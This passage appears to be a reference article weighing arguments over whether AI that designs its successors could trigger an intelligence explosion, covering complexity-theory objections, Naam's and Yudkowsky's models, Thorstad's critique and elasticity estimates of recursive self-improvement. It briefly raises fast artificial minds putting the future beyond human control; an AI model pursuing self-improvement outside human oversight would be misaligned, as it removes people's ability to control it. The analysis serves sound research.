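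The proof shows that every fast method fails on some distribution, which may differ from method to method. The conclusion about AI requires every fast method to fail on one particular distribution, human behaviour. That doesn't follow, because a method that fails on some other distribution could still succeed on human behaviour.

3-SAT shows how much this matters, because it is NP-hard but includes many easy puzzles. Suppose that a host has to draw up a guest list under four conditions:

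- Ann comes or Bob comes.
- Ann stays away or Cal comes.
- Bob stays away or Cal comes.
- Cal stays away or Dee comes.

If Cal stays away, the second and third conditions keep Ann and Bob away too, which violates the first. So Cal must come, and therefore Dee must too. Inviting Ann meets the first condition, so the host has a solution. Each condition has only two parts, so if one fails, the other must hold. Assuming that one guest comes or stays away can therefore settle what other guests must do. For 1,000 guests, the host would need to test at most 2,000 such assumptions, although there are 2^1000 possible guest lists. With three parts, a failed part still leaves a choice between the other two, and these choices multiply.

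The host can turn any two-part condition into a three-part one by writing one part twice, so these easy puzzles all belong to the hard class. To prove that a newspaper's puzzles were intractable, someone would have to show that the newspaper prints hard ones. The Ingenia theorem does not show that learning human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would imply that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection with labels for what the photographs show. Replacing "AGI" with "image recognition in ImageNet" throughout the proof leaves the mathematics unchanged. Yet neural networks had learned to classify these photographs by 2012.

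Even if the theorem's defenders considered only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently, on the grounds that human behaviour comes from a physical process, that would still leave a vast range of distributions that look nothing like human behaviour. The restriction can also make learning easier. Blanc, Koch and colleagues proved that one class of functions takes exponentially many examples to learn if the learner must cope with every distribution, but can be learned in polynomial time if the distributions must be efficiently sampleable. Human behaviour is far more restricted than that, since human chess moves, for instance, mostly obey the rules of chess.

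### What a repair would need

To prove the claim about people, one would have to reduce a hard problem to human behaviour in particular. Guerzhoy thinks this requires a precise mathematical definition of "human-like", which the paper doesn't give. Having a single target is also a problem in complexity theory. If some program A generates human behaviour, as the paper assumes, and K is large enough, then a method that ignores the data and prints A solves the problem. Nobody knows how to write that method, but a problem counts as tractable if a fast method exists, even if nobody knows it. So a proof would probably have to cover a family of possible minds, and somebody would have to define which minds belong to it.

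Another way to defend the theorem is to look for some part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. Van Rooij and colleagues note that people with pen and paper can in principle compute anything a computer can, so perhaps human behaviour includes the hard cases. This is probably the best defence, but it isn't yet a proof. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is limited. If they write down the intermediate steps and the data include them, learning may become much easier. People may also mostly use algorithms that already exist as computer code, which could be in the training data.

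If the data omit the steps, the task may be hard for people too, in which case failing at it would hardly count against an AI system. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret one-time pad, a random key as long as the message. A model doesn't have to predict everything to be human-like. Fortnow suggests in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* that models cope with complex systems by learning probabilities they can compute, even when the process that produced the data is more complicated. A model that couldn't predict the encrypted message could still produce one that looked just as random.

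A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the same examples. Suppose a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the roughly one million strings of 20 bits. If every way of labelling the strings is equally likely, 1,000 examples give no information about the rest. But a learner that assumes the label is a copy of one of the 20 bits can usually identify which one from ten random examples. Its success comes mostly from that assumption, which helps only if it is true. Guerzhoy's example of inductive bias is the convolutional network, a neural network whose design suits natural images.

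A learner with the wrong bias can fail to learn even a simple rule. For example, a lamp might be connected to 100 switches and be on whenever an odd number of switches from a secret selection are on. Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which makes many small changes, each in a direction that reduces the errors. *The subset parity learning problem*, an online essay, discusses a proof that no gradient-based method can find the selection in polynomial time. When the switches are set at random, a guess that is wrong about just one switch predicts the lamp no better than a coin toss, so the learner can't tell that it is close. Yet the school method for solving simultaneous equations, adapted to odd and even numbers, finds the selection from slightly more than 100 examples.

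*The Power of Random Features* (2025) concludes more generally that gradient descent is severely limited if it has to work for every distribution, and that a much simpler kind of model can then replace the neural network. In practice, large networks do much better than such simple models, presumably because real data have structure that suits the networks. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that anybody knows the right inductive bias for human-like AI, and he accepts that it may never be found, but that doesn't prove that it can't be.

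### What the theorem does establish

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, restates the result as a narrower claim. Under standard assumptions, a computer can efficiently generate examples of some functions that systems like today's language models cannot learn. The theorem supports this claim, and it rules out a universal learner that could pick up any learnable pattern from examples alone. Theorists have known since the 1980s that some functions are unlearnable, so this result is less surprising than a proof about human minds would be.

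Van Rooij has also stated the theorem more carefully. According to a 2024 report in the Dutch online journal Neerlandistiek on one of her talks, learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This version is much closer to what the proof supports, but engineers can reply that they do make additional assumptions. In a later article on psychology and AI, van Rooij and Guest repeat the claim that AI systems are decoys and cannot scale, and they don't address Guerzhoy's objection.

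Guerzhoy also argues from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced beings with human-level language. If that were an intractable problem, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here, and he would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP. This is a fair challenge to the view that no physical process could produce such beings in a feasible time. It is weaker against the Ingenia theorem, which is about learning from records of human behaviour. Evolution did not learn from such records, and it took billions of years across a whole planet, so its success doesn't show that engineers can do the same in decades.

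An intelligence explosion might not require human-like AI. Chess programs beat every grandmaster without playing like humans, and a system could perhaps do AI research without thinking or behaving like a human researcher. AI-by-Learning defines success only as resemblance to people, so its theorem would not rule this out even if the proof were repaired.

None of this shows that AGI is tractable. Guerzhoy says he has not proved the opposite of the original claim, and he agrees with van Rooij and her co-authors that no proof makes AGI inevitable. Learning to behave like a person could still be infeasible for a reason the theorem doesn't capture, or it could require more data than people will ever record.

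## Whether each improvement in AI makes the next one harder

If people build an AI as capable as a good human researcher and it starts to design its successors, each generation would be better at the work than the last. But the work might also get harder, and whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on which happens faster.

### Chalmers's argument by induction

Chalmers argued for an intelligence explosion from a series of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He distinguishes AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average person, from AI+, which is more intelligent than any person, and AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+ within decades, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ within decades. Each premise assumes that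 nothing, such as a war or a decision to stop, prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create others.

The step from AI+ to AI++ is a version of Good's argument. The first AI+ is AI₁, and δ is the margin by which it is more intelligent than its creator. AIₙ₊₁ is any system created by AIₙ that is more intelligent than AIₙ by at least δ. If every AIₙ produces an AIₙ₊₁, the series never ends. To ensure that the steps add up to a large increase, Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. With steps of 10 per cent, it would take 49 generations to reach that multiple.

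The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. For example, a designer that is 10 per cent more intelligent must be able to design a system that is 10 per cent more intelligent. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of AI, one size of step and the first hundred or so generations. The argument can also use programming ability instead of a general measure of intelligence, if better programmers can create systems that are proportionately better at programming. Other abilities would then increase only if they correlate with programming ability, which Chalmers finds more plausible for science than for happiness.

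Chalmers also describes how the thesis might fail. A 10 per cent gain might lead to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, halving each time. Compounded for ever, these gains come to about 21 per cent. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains like this reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series because they require every step to be at least δ. That is correct, but McDermott can still deny that every AIₙ will produce an AIₙ₊₁. Chalmers accepted that his argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis and was disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on it.

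A teacher in one of his audiences offered a parody. A superteacher is someone we have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and there is only so much a human brain can learn. AI designers may escape that limit on learning, because they can redesign the "brain" as well as teach it. But that claim about AI needs its own evidence, which Good's reasoning doesn't provide.

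### Doing a task and improving at it

Walsh thought that arguments like Chalmers's confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. Chalmers expected that if machine learning produced a human-level AI, people would soon be able to improve the learning algorithm. Walsh saw no reason to expect this. A program that learns to prove theorems has not learned how to improve its own learning method. By 2016, neural networks had become much better at recognising speech and images, but this had not improved their learning algorithms, which people still had to work hard to improve. Walsh thought that people, too, find it easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general, and average performance on IQ tests has risen only slowly over a century.

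Yampolskiy answered that a system superior to people in every field would also be superior in AI research. That follows from the definition, but we can't infer from it how much improvement remains to be found. He conceded that Walsh's is probably the strongest objection to an intelligence explosion.

Walsh's evidence is now out of date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives what it calls minor examples of AI helping to improve AI. AI systems have found better methods for training neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, an operation that neural networks use constantly. They also help write the code for new systems and run experiments to improve them. So ability at particular tasks now contributes to better AI, but these examples don't show that each contribution leads to another of the same size.

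### Naam's model

In 2014 the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam tried to quantify this in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* by comparing designing a mind with simulating molecules. Exact simulation is infeasible for more than a few electrons, and even the fastest approximate methods take time that grows with the square of the problem's size. Paul Baumbart, a reader, modeled in a spreadsheet how an AI's intelligence would grow if designing minds were similarly difficult. According to a follow-up post that Gwern quotes, the spreadsheet defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research and assumes that a mind of intelligence 1 can create a mind of intelligence 2.

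Let 1 be the ability of the whole team that builds the first AI. If difficulty grows as the square of intelligence, a mind of intelligence I takes I² units of work to build. The team built a mind of 2, so it did four units of work. A mind of intelligence I does I times as much in the same period, or 4I units, so its successor satisfies I(next)² = 4I. In other words:

I(next) = 2 × √I

If the team's intelligence is set at 1, the successive AIs have intelligences of 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67. The second AI is about 41 per cent more intelligent than the first, the third 19 per cent more than the second, and the fourth 9 per cent more than the third. The series approaches 4 but never reaches it, so self-improvement never quite doubles the first AI's intelligence.

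The first generation gains one doubling, and each later generation gains half as many as the one before. The total approaches two doublings, so the ceiling is 4. Walsh illustrates diminishing returns with a similar series, in which each change is half the size of the last and the system never more than doubles its intelligence. The total gain in his series approaches twice the first change, so the limit is a doubling if the first change adds half the starting level.

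If difficulty grows as I to the power p, the formula becomes I(next) = 2 × I^(1/p). For any p above 1, the ceiling is 2^(p/(p−1)).

| Difficulty exponent p | Level after ten generations | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | none |
| 1.1 | 108 | 2,048 |
| 1.2 | 33 | 64 |
| 1.5 | 7.7 | 8 |
| 2 | just under 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Naam concludes that takeoff happens only if the difficulty is linear or very close to it. The table supports this, but it also shows how much the result depends on p. The value of 2 comes from an analogy with chemistry, where the size of a problem is the number of particles, and nobody has shown that intelligence behaves like a number of particles.

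The first version of Naam's post, which Gwern also quotes, said instead that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. This figure probably comes from giving the AI two units of work instead of eight, since √2 is 1.41, or about 70 per cent of 2. But by that reckoning the team had only one unit of work and could never have built a mind with an intelligence of 2. Gwern also pointed out that the AI could copy itself and get a successor 100 per cent as intelligent. Naam later changed the figure to 40 per cent more intelligent, which agrees with the formula.

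Even a ceiling of 4 is high, because the unit is the ability of a whole team. An AI four times as good at AI research as the thousands of people who built the first one would be superintelligent, at least in that field. Gwern similarly objects that neither Good nor Vinge said intelligence must increase for ever, and that what matters is whether the improvements end above the human level. Naam expected the first smarter-than-human AI to be far less capable than all the people and computers that produced it, but the formula's ceiling is the same wherever the series starts. An AI with 1 per cent of the team's ability would build one with 20 per cent, then 89 per cent, then 189 per cent.

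### Time, computers, copies and a fresh start

The formula assumes that every generation has the same amount of time and computing power, and that a single mind does all the work and designs its successor from scratch. The calculations below, which are this reference's and not Naam's, change these assumptions but keep p at 2.

A mind of intelligence 4 takes 16 units of work to build. A mind of intelligence 2 does 8 units per period, so it needs two periods to build one. A mind of intelligence 8 takes 64 units, and a mind of intelligence 4 does 16 per period, so it needs four. Each doubling takes twice as long as the last, but intelligence keeps rising by the same amount in every period, with no ceiling.

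More computing power also removes the limit on growth. If computing power doubles each generation, and twice the computing power does twice the work, the series becomes 1, 2, 4, 8. Gwern criticised Naam for assuming a fixed amount of computation, and noted that one could equally say each doubling of intelligence requires more computation than the last. An AI that can acquire more computers can keep improving. But if people pay for the computers, the growth is not self-sustaining, and the AI's own improvement explains only part of it.

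Running more copies of each AI raises the ceiling but doesn't remove it. If 1,000 copies divide the work perfectly, the ceiling rises from 4 to 4,000. In practice, the copies would repeat some of each other's work and have to wait for each other's results, so the ceiling would be lower than 4,000.

The assumption of a fresh start is probably the least realistic. Engineers usually keep most of an existing design and improve it. In that case, a mind of I has to do only the extra work between its own level and the next one. The original team goes from 1 to 2, which takes 4 − 1 = 3 units of work, so a mind of I does 3I units per period. The formula becomes:

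I(next) = √(I² + 3I)

This gives 2, 3.16, 4.41 and 5.72 for the first four generations, and about 14 after ten. The total has no ceiling, and the gain per generation slowly approaches 1.5. But a steady gain is a shrinking percentage of a rising total, so growth is slower than exponential.

The ceiling therefore depends on Naam's assumptions about how the work is done as well as on the difficulty. His broader conclusion holds up better, because none of these changes makes the doubling time keep shrinking at p = 2. That would happen only if the ability to do research grew faster than the difficulty, a comparison economists make with elasticities.

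### Gains that shrink but never stop

Yampolskiy also replied to Walsh that diminishing returns don't imply a limit on total improvement, because the terms of the harmonic series (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on) keep shrinking but their sum grows without limit.

The harmonic series (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...) does grow without limit, but so slowly that it takes about 1.5 × 10⁴³ terms to pass 100. An AI whose gains followed this series would have no upper limit, but if each generation took a week, it would make almost no progress after the first few years. Yampolskiy also raises the possibility that a system's discoveries might have larger effects as the system improves, in which case returns might not diminish at all.

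*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that even gains like these can produce a literal singularity, with infinite growth in finite time, if generation times shrink quickly enough. This happens, for example, if generation n takes 1/n^1.01 units of time. But if generations can't become shorter than some minimum, there is no literal singularity, no matter how large the gains. According to the paper, such a minimum is very likely, since training a model or making a new chip takes time. An intelligence explosion could still happen, with growth faster than exponential until the generations stopped getting shorter.

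### Whether good ideas run out

The models do not show how fast the difficulty grows. In a passage that Walsh quotes, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that a "complexity brake" slows science. As researchers understand a natural system better, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. Allen and Greaves thought this would slow progress towards understanding human cognition. Walsh adds that even if an AI improves exponentially, the problems it must solve to become more intelligent may get harder at a faster rate.

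The brake may matter less for AI than for brain science. Chalmers noted that machine learning and artificial evolution could take a route quite different from human intelligence, and that people could copy a brain without understanding much of how it works. Engineers have improved AI systems a great deal without a complete theory of cognition, but they may run into a similar problem when they try to understand and improve those systems.

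In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad gives more evidence that research gets harder as it advances. He compares it to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a trend known as Moore's law, but by the end it took 18 times as much research effort to sustain that rate. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't solve this, because the difficulty comes from the problems themselves.

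Chips are the most relevant example, but they don't clearly support his conclusion. Doubling every two years between 1971 and 2014 would have increased the number of transistors per chip about three-million-fold, while the research effort increased 18-fold. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, the same number of chips could perhaps have run millions of times as many of them by 2014, so their numbers would have grown much faster than the difficulty of the research. This rough comparison assumes that many copies can work together efficiently, and it leaves out the factories, money and energy that better chips require. Still, it shows that falling research productivity can't settle the question unless we also know how fast the supply of research grows.

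Thorstad has other reasons for doubt. Sustained explosive growth is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Bottlenecks limit how much a process can speed up. If nine-tenths of it becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't change, it is only ten times as fast. Chips also face physical limits, since the best transistors are only about ten atoms across. Fast growth often doesn't last. In 1960, a well-known model of the world's population predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. It is now a little over 8 billion, and growth has slowed.

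He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves.

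In chess and Go, whether each improvement makes the next one harder depends on how playing strength is measured. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the usual measure, the Elo rating, is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in ratings is an exponential rise in the odds. Komodo's rating was only about 17 per cent higher than Carlsen's, but that meant odds of about 15 to 1 in its favour. Both descriptions are correct, so a linear rise in ratings doesn't by itself show that returns are poor. Thorstad can fairly reply that anyone who claims exponential growth in intelligence should say which scale they mean, and why progress on that scale makes a system better at designing AI.

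### How Chalmers and Bostrom defend steady returns

Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He said the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, but it enabled Turing to design a computer when the average person would design nothing of importance. So a 10 per cent gain in ability might well lead to a gain of more than 10 per cent in the next generation.

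Thorstad's criticism of this example is convincing. The example comes from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries, so it can't show what happens after many rounds of improvement. It also equates intelligence with design ability, though many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers. Turing's machines may also have had no ability to design other machines, which is the ability that has to grow.

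Chalmers had another argument, which doesn't depend on Turing. He accepted that any one method of improvement will run out, but expected more intelligent systems to find new methods. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that progress must stop when a particular method does, but it doesn't show that new methods will arrive often enough to keep the gains from shrinking.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom models how fast AI improves. As Thorstad explains, Bostrom divides the effort put into improving AI by the problem's "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. If an AI does the work, and its effort is proportional to its intelligence I, constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth. Bostrom also considers recalcitrance that falls as 1/I, in which case intelligence grows at a rate proportional to I² and follows the hyperbolic curve of a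 true singularity.

Falling recalcitrance would mean that each improvement makes the next one easier. Bostrom supported this assumption by claiming that AI systems double in capacity about every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that effort has not been constant, since chip research has increased 18-fold, and that doubling hardware does not double intelligence. He is right that Moore's law doesn't support Bostrom's assumption. But an explosion could still happen if recalcitrance rose slowly and the supply of AI research rose fast enough. Thorstad also argues specifically against the claim that growth will continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He accepts that diminishing returns may not severely hinder more modest advances, which could still take AI beyond the human level.

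### Researchers who can improve themselves

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls the central issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI could use its intelligence to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, then use the resulting gain in intelligence to do the same again. The issue is how much intelligence each round adds.

He illustrates this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called k. The reaction dies down if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until the team stopped it after 28 minutes. It grew this slowly only because a small fraction of the neutrons came out after a delay. Without the delay, the same k would have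 doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. A small difference in the return or in the time each round takes can therefore change the result completely.

Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for AI:

- In a "fizzle", k is below 1. Each improvement leads to a smaller one, and progress soon stops. Naam's model at p = 2 is an example, with each generation gaining half as many doublings as the last.
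- In a "combustion", k is slightly above 1. AI gradually speeds up the economy, and no single system contributes more than a small part of the progress.
- In an "explosion", k is well above 1 and the rounds are short. An AI quickly improves its own software or acquires much more hardware, without waiting for new chip factories.

He uses the nuclear reaction to introduce the idea and doesn't claim that intelligence behaves like uranium. His evidence for high returns comes partly from evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as going from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so producing better brains doesn't seem to have become exponentially harder. He admits that this argument is extremely simplified. Two intervals are also too few to distinguish constant difficulty from difficulty that grows quadratically, and in Naam's model that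 difference determines whether there is a ceiling.

His other argument is stronger. People have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers, but they could never use those gains to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the way they learn. An AI could do the equivalent, so estimates of its returns based on human history may be too low.

In one of Naam's best-known examples, Naam argues that corporations are superhuman intelligences already working to improve themselves. Intel used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then helped design the next ones. The result was Moore's law, with a roughly constant doubling time, rather than an explosion. But Intel could improve only its tools, and its engineers were no more intelligent after 20 generations of chips. The example is therefore good evidence that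 better tools alone don't produce an explosion, but much weaker evidence about a system in which the researchers improve too.

Another novelist, William Hertling, replied to Naam in a blog post. He agreed that an AI would not become vastly more intelligent within days or weeks, and added that trying out improvements would take too long. In his example, the first AI needs 10,000 computers and has 1,000 possible improvements to try. If each takes ten hours of training and two of testing, and the AI can try only one at a time, trying them all takes 1.4 years.

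But Hertling expected a slower takeoff. The best chess program can run on millions of computers, so computers together have far more chess ability than people do, and the same could happen with a general AI. If computing power doubles every 18 months, an AI that needs 10,000 computers at first will need 100 after ten years and one after 20. By then, the same 10,000 computers could instead run it up to 10,000 times as fast. At that speed, the 1.4-year round of tests would take a little over an hour.

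Hertling's forecast assumes that computers keep improving at that rate for 20 years, which Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt. A slower rate would only delay the result, as long as computers kept getting cheaper. The result also wouldn't require any artificial mind to design a better one. Hertling calls it a singularity because a civilisation of fast artificial minds would make the future unknowable and probably put it beyond our control.

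## When AI research by AI would speed itself up, and what could hold it back

Economists use elasticities to compare gains in AI's research ability with the growing difficulty of the research. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the other inputs stay the same. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use elasticities to work out when AI progress would keep accelerating even if all outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers and the computing power for training models ("training compute"), stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Researchers can try to measure elasticities, unlike the exponent in Naam's 2014 model.

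### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

The starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology. Here the technology is algorithmic efficiency, A. If a new method trains an equally capable model with half the compute, A doubles. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Jones's equation is:

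Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Ȧ is the rate at which A rises, and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly good ideas run out. If L stays the same, a 1 per cent rise in A changes Ȧ by about 1 − β per cent. Exponential growth requires Ȧ to rise in proportion to A, so growth slows if β is above zero and L is fixed. Studies of industries from farming to computer chips put β well above zero, as the growing research effort behind Moore's law suggests.

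Cunningham and colleagues then add AI capability, C. Better algorithms raise C, and more capable AI finds better algorithms sooner. The elasticities multiply along this loop. If a 1 per cent rise in A raises C by 0.5 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in C speeds up discovery by 1.2 per cent, then a 1 per cent rise in A speeds up discovery by 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 per cent through the loop. If the direct effect in Jones's equation is 0.5, the total elasticity, E, is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1.

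Acceleration sustains itself if E is above 1. To see why, treat E as constant, which makes Ȧ proportional to A^E. The growth rate is Ȧ/A, so it is proportional to A^(E−1). If E is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises. If E is below 1, it falls. If E is exactly 1, it never changes, and growth is exponential. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the doubling before it. If the first one takes a year, the results are:

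| Total elasticity E | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 years | 22.6 years | 75 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 years | 16 days | 3.3 years |

In the last row, infinitely many doublings would fit into 3.4 years, which is the hyperbolic growth of a literal singularity. But E would have to stay at 1.5 forever, and Cunningham and colleagues expect elasticities to change as research runs into bottlenecks.

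Full automation is not part of the condition. If AI took over every research job while E was below 1, progress could jump, but it would then slow down again unless outside inputs kept growing. Good overlooked this possibility when he wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) independently derived a similar threshold. He divides the strength of the feedback from AI's research ability by the rate at which research gets harder, and calls the result R. Like Yudkowsky's k, R must be above 1 for a small gain to grow from one development cycle to the next. More money or compute can speed up progress without changing R, so fast progress alone isn't evidence that R is above 1. A system that has just crossed the threshold may also accelerate too slowly at first for anyone to notice.

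Companies learn from each other, so the whole industry can cross the threshold before any company does on its own. If two identical laboratories each have an R of 0.7 alone, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements, their joint R is 1.1.

### How close AI research is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and compute for experiments into one quantity, research effort. They then need three numbers to compare the condition with data.

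The first is the return to research, which is the percentage by which a 1 per cent increase in research effort eventually raises A. When growth is steady, the return equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of effort. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that A triples every year. Research effort probably tripled each year too, since the staff of leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. The return is therefore about 1.

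The second number is how much a rise in A adds to capability. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes for each model from many standard tests. Across models, 1 per cent more training compute goes with a score about 0.065 points higher. They assume that 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount, because doubling either one doubles what a laboratory can get out of a training run.

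The third is how much one point on the index raises research effort. Almost no direct evidence exists for this, so they work out how large the effect would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. If one point raises effort by x per cent, then a 1 per cent rise in A, which adds 0.065 points, raises effort by 0.065x per cent. With a return of 1, that eventually raises A by another 0.065x per cent. This second gain must be larger than the original 1 per cent, so x must be above about 15.

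Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15 per cent more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, a system that writes and runs code with little supervision. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9 per cent per point, since 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

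Even 9 per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4 per cent a point. The engineers were also describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Engineering is only part of research, so a fourfold gain in engineering raises total research effort less than fourfold.

The threshold of 15 per cent is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. That figure would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, because laboratories are using far more compute to run AI researchers, and that would raise the threshold again. The calibration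 is therefore only weak evidence that AI progress had not become self-sustaining by September 2026.

Other figures in the paper also suggest that the gain is below the threshold. A laboratory can get more research from AI by using a better model or by running more copies of the same one. Estimates from 2023 imply that one index point is worth about 15 to 30 per cent more copies. If the laboratory spends its money efficiently, the percentage rise in research effort is roughly the percentage rise in copies multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running them. Even at 30 per cent more copies, that share would have to be about half for one point to raise effort by 15 per cent. No laboratory publishes the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments.

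But the gain per point is probably rising. They note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. If AI supplied unlimited thinking while compute stayed fixed, progress would depend on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, thinking and compute can largely replace each other, but if it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve.

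Suppose research uses one unit of labour and one of compute, weighted equally. If σ is 2, multiplying labour by 100 raises research effort about 30-fold, and more labour raises it further without limit. If σ is 0.5, the same increase in labour raises effort only 1.98-fold, and no amount of labour can raise it beyond twofold.

Two of Cunningham's co-authors, Whitfill and Wu, had already tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected figures on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and σ measures how strongly the companies responded by using more compute per employee.

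The first version of their model counts all research compute equally and gives a σ of 2.58, which means that thinking can easily replace compute. The second counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives a σ of −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without more of these experiments.

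The two versions give different results because the companies' models were growing. Compute became cheaper per unit, and companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution of compute for labor. But experiments close to the size of the largest models needed more and more compute, so their price rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests that researchers couldn't do without them.

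If the first version is right, an intelligence explosion from software alone would be plausible. The gains from AI research would still have to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and Whitfill and Wu describe the evidence on that as mixed. If the second version is right, such an explosion would require A's direct effect in Jones's equation to be above 1. If it were above 1, a fixed number of human researchers could have started an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

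Neither estimate is reliable enough to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate "badly wrong". The first estimate uses raw compute, but if that were the right measure, accounting for the size of the companies' models shouldn't have changed the result, and it changed it completely. The first estimate also fell to 0.89, just on the side of complements, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently.

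One reply is that researchers can run smaller experiments. If results from models a thousandth of the size carry over to the largest ones, a laboratory can run 1,000 times as many tests with the same computing power. A fixed advantage like this raises the limit on progress but doesn't remove it. An AI that kept getting better at predicting results for large models from tests on small ones would keep raising that limit.

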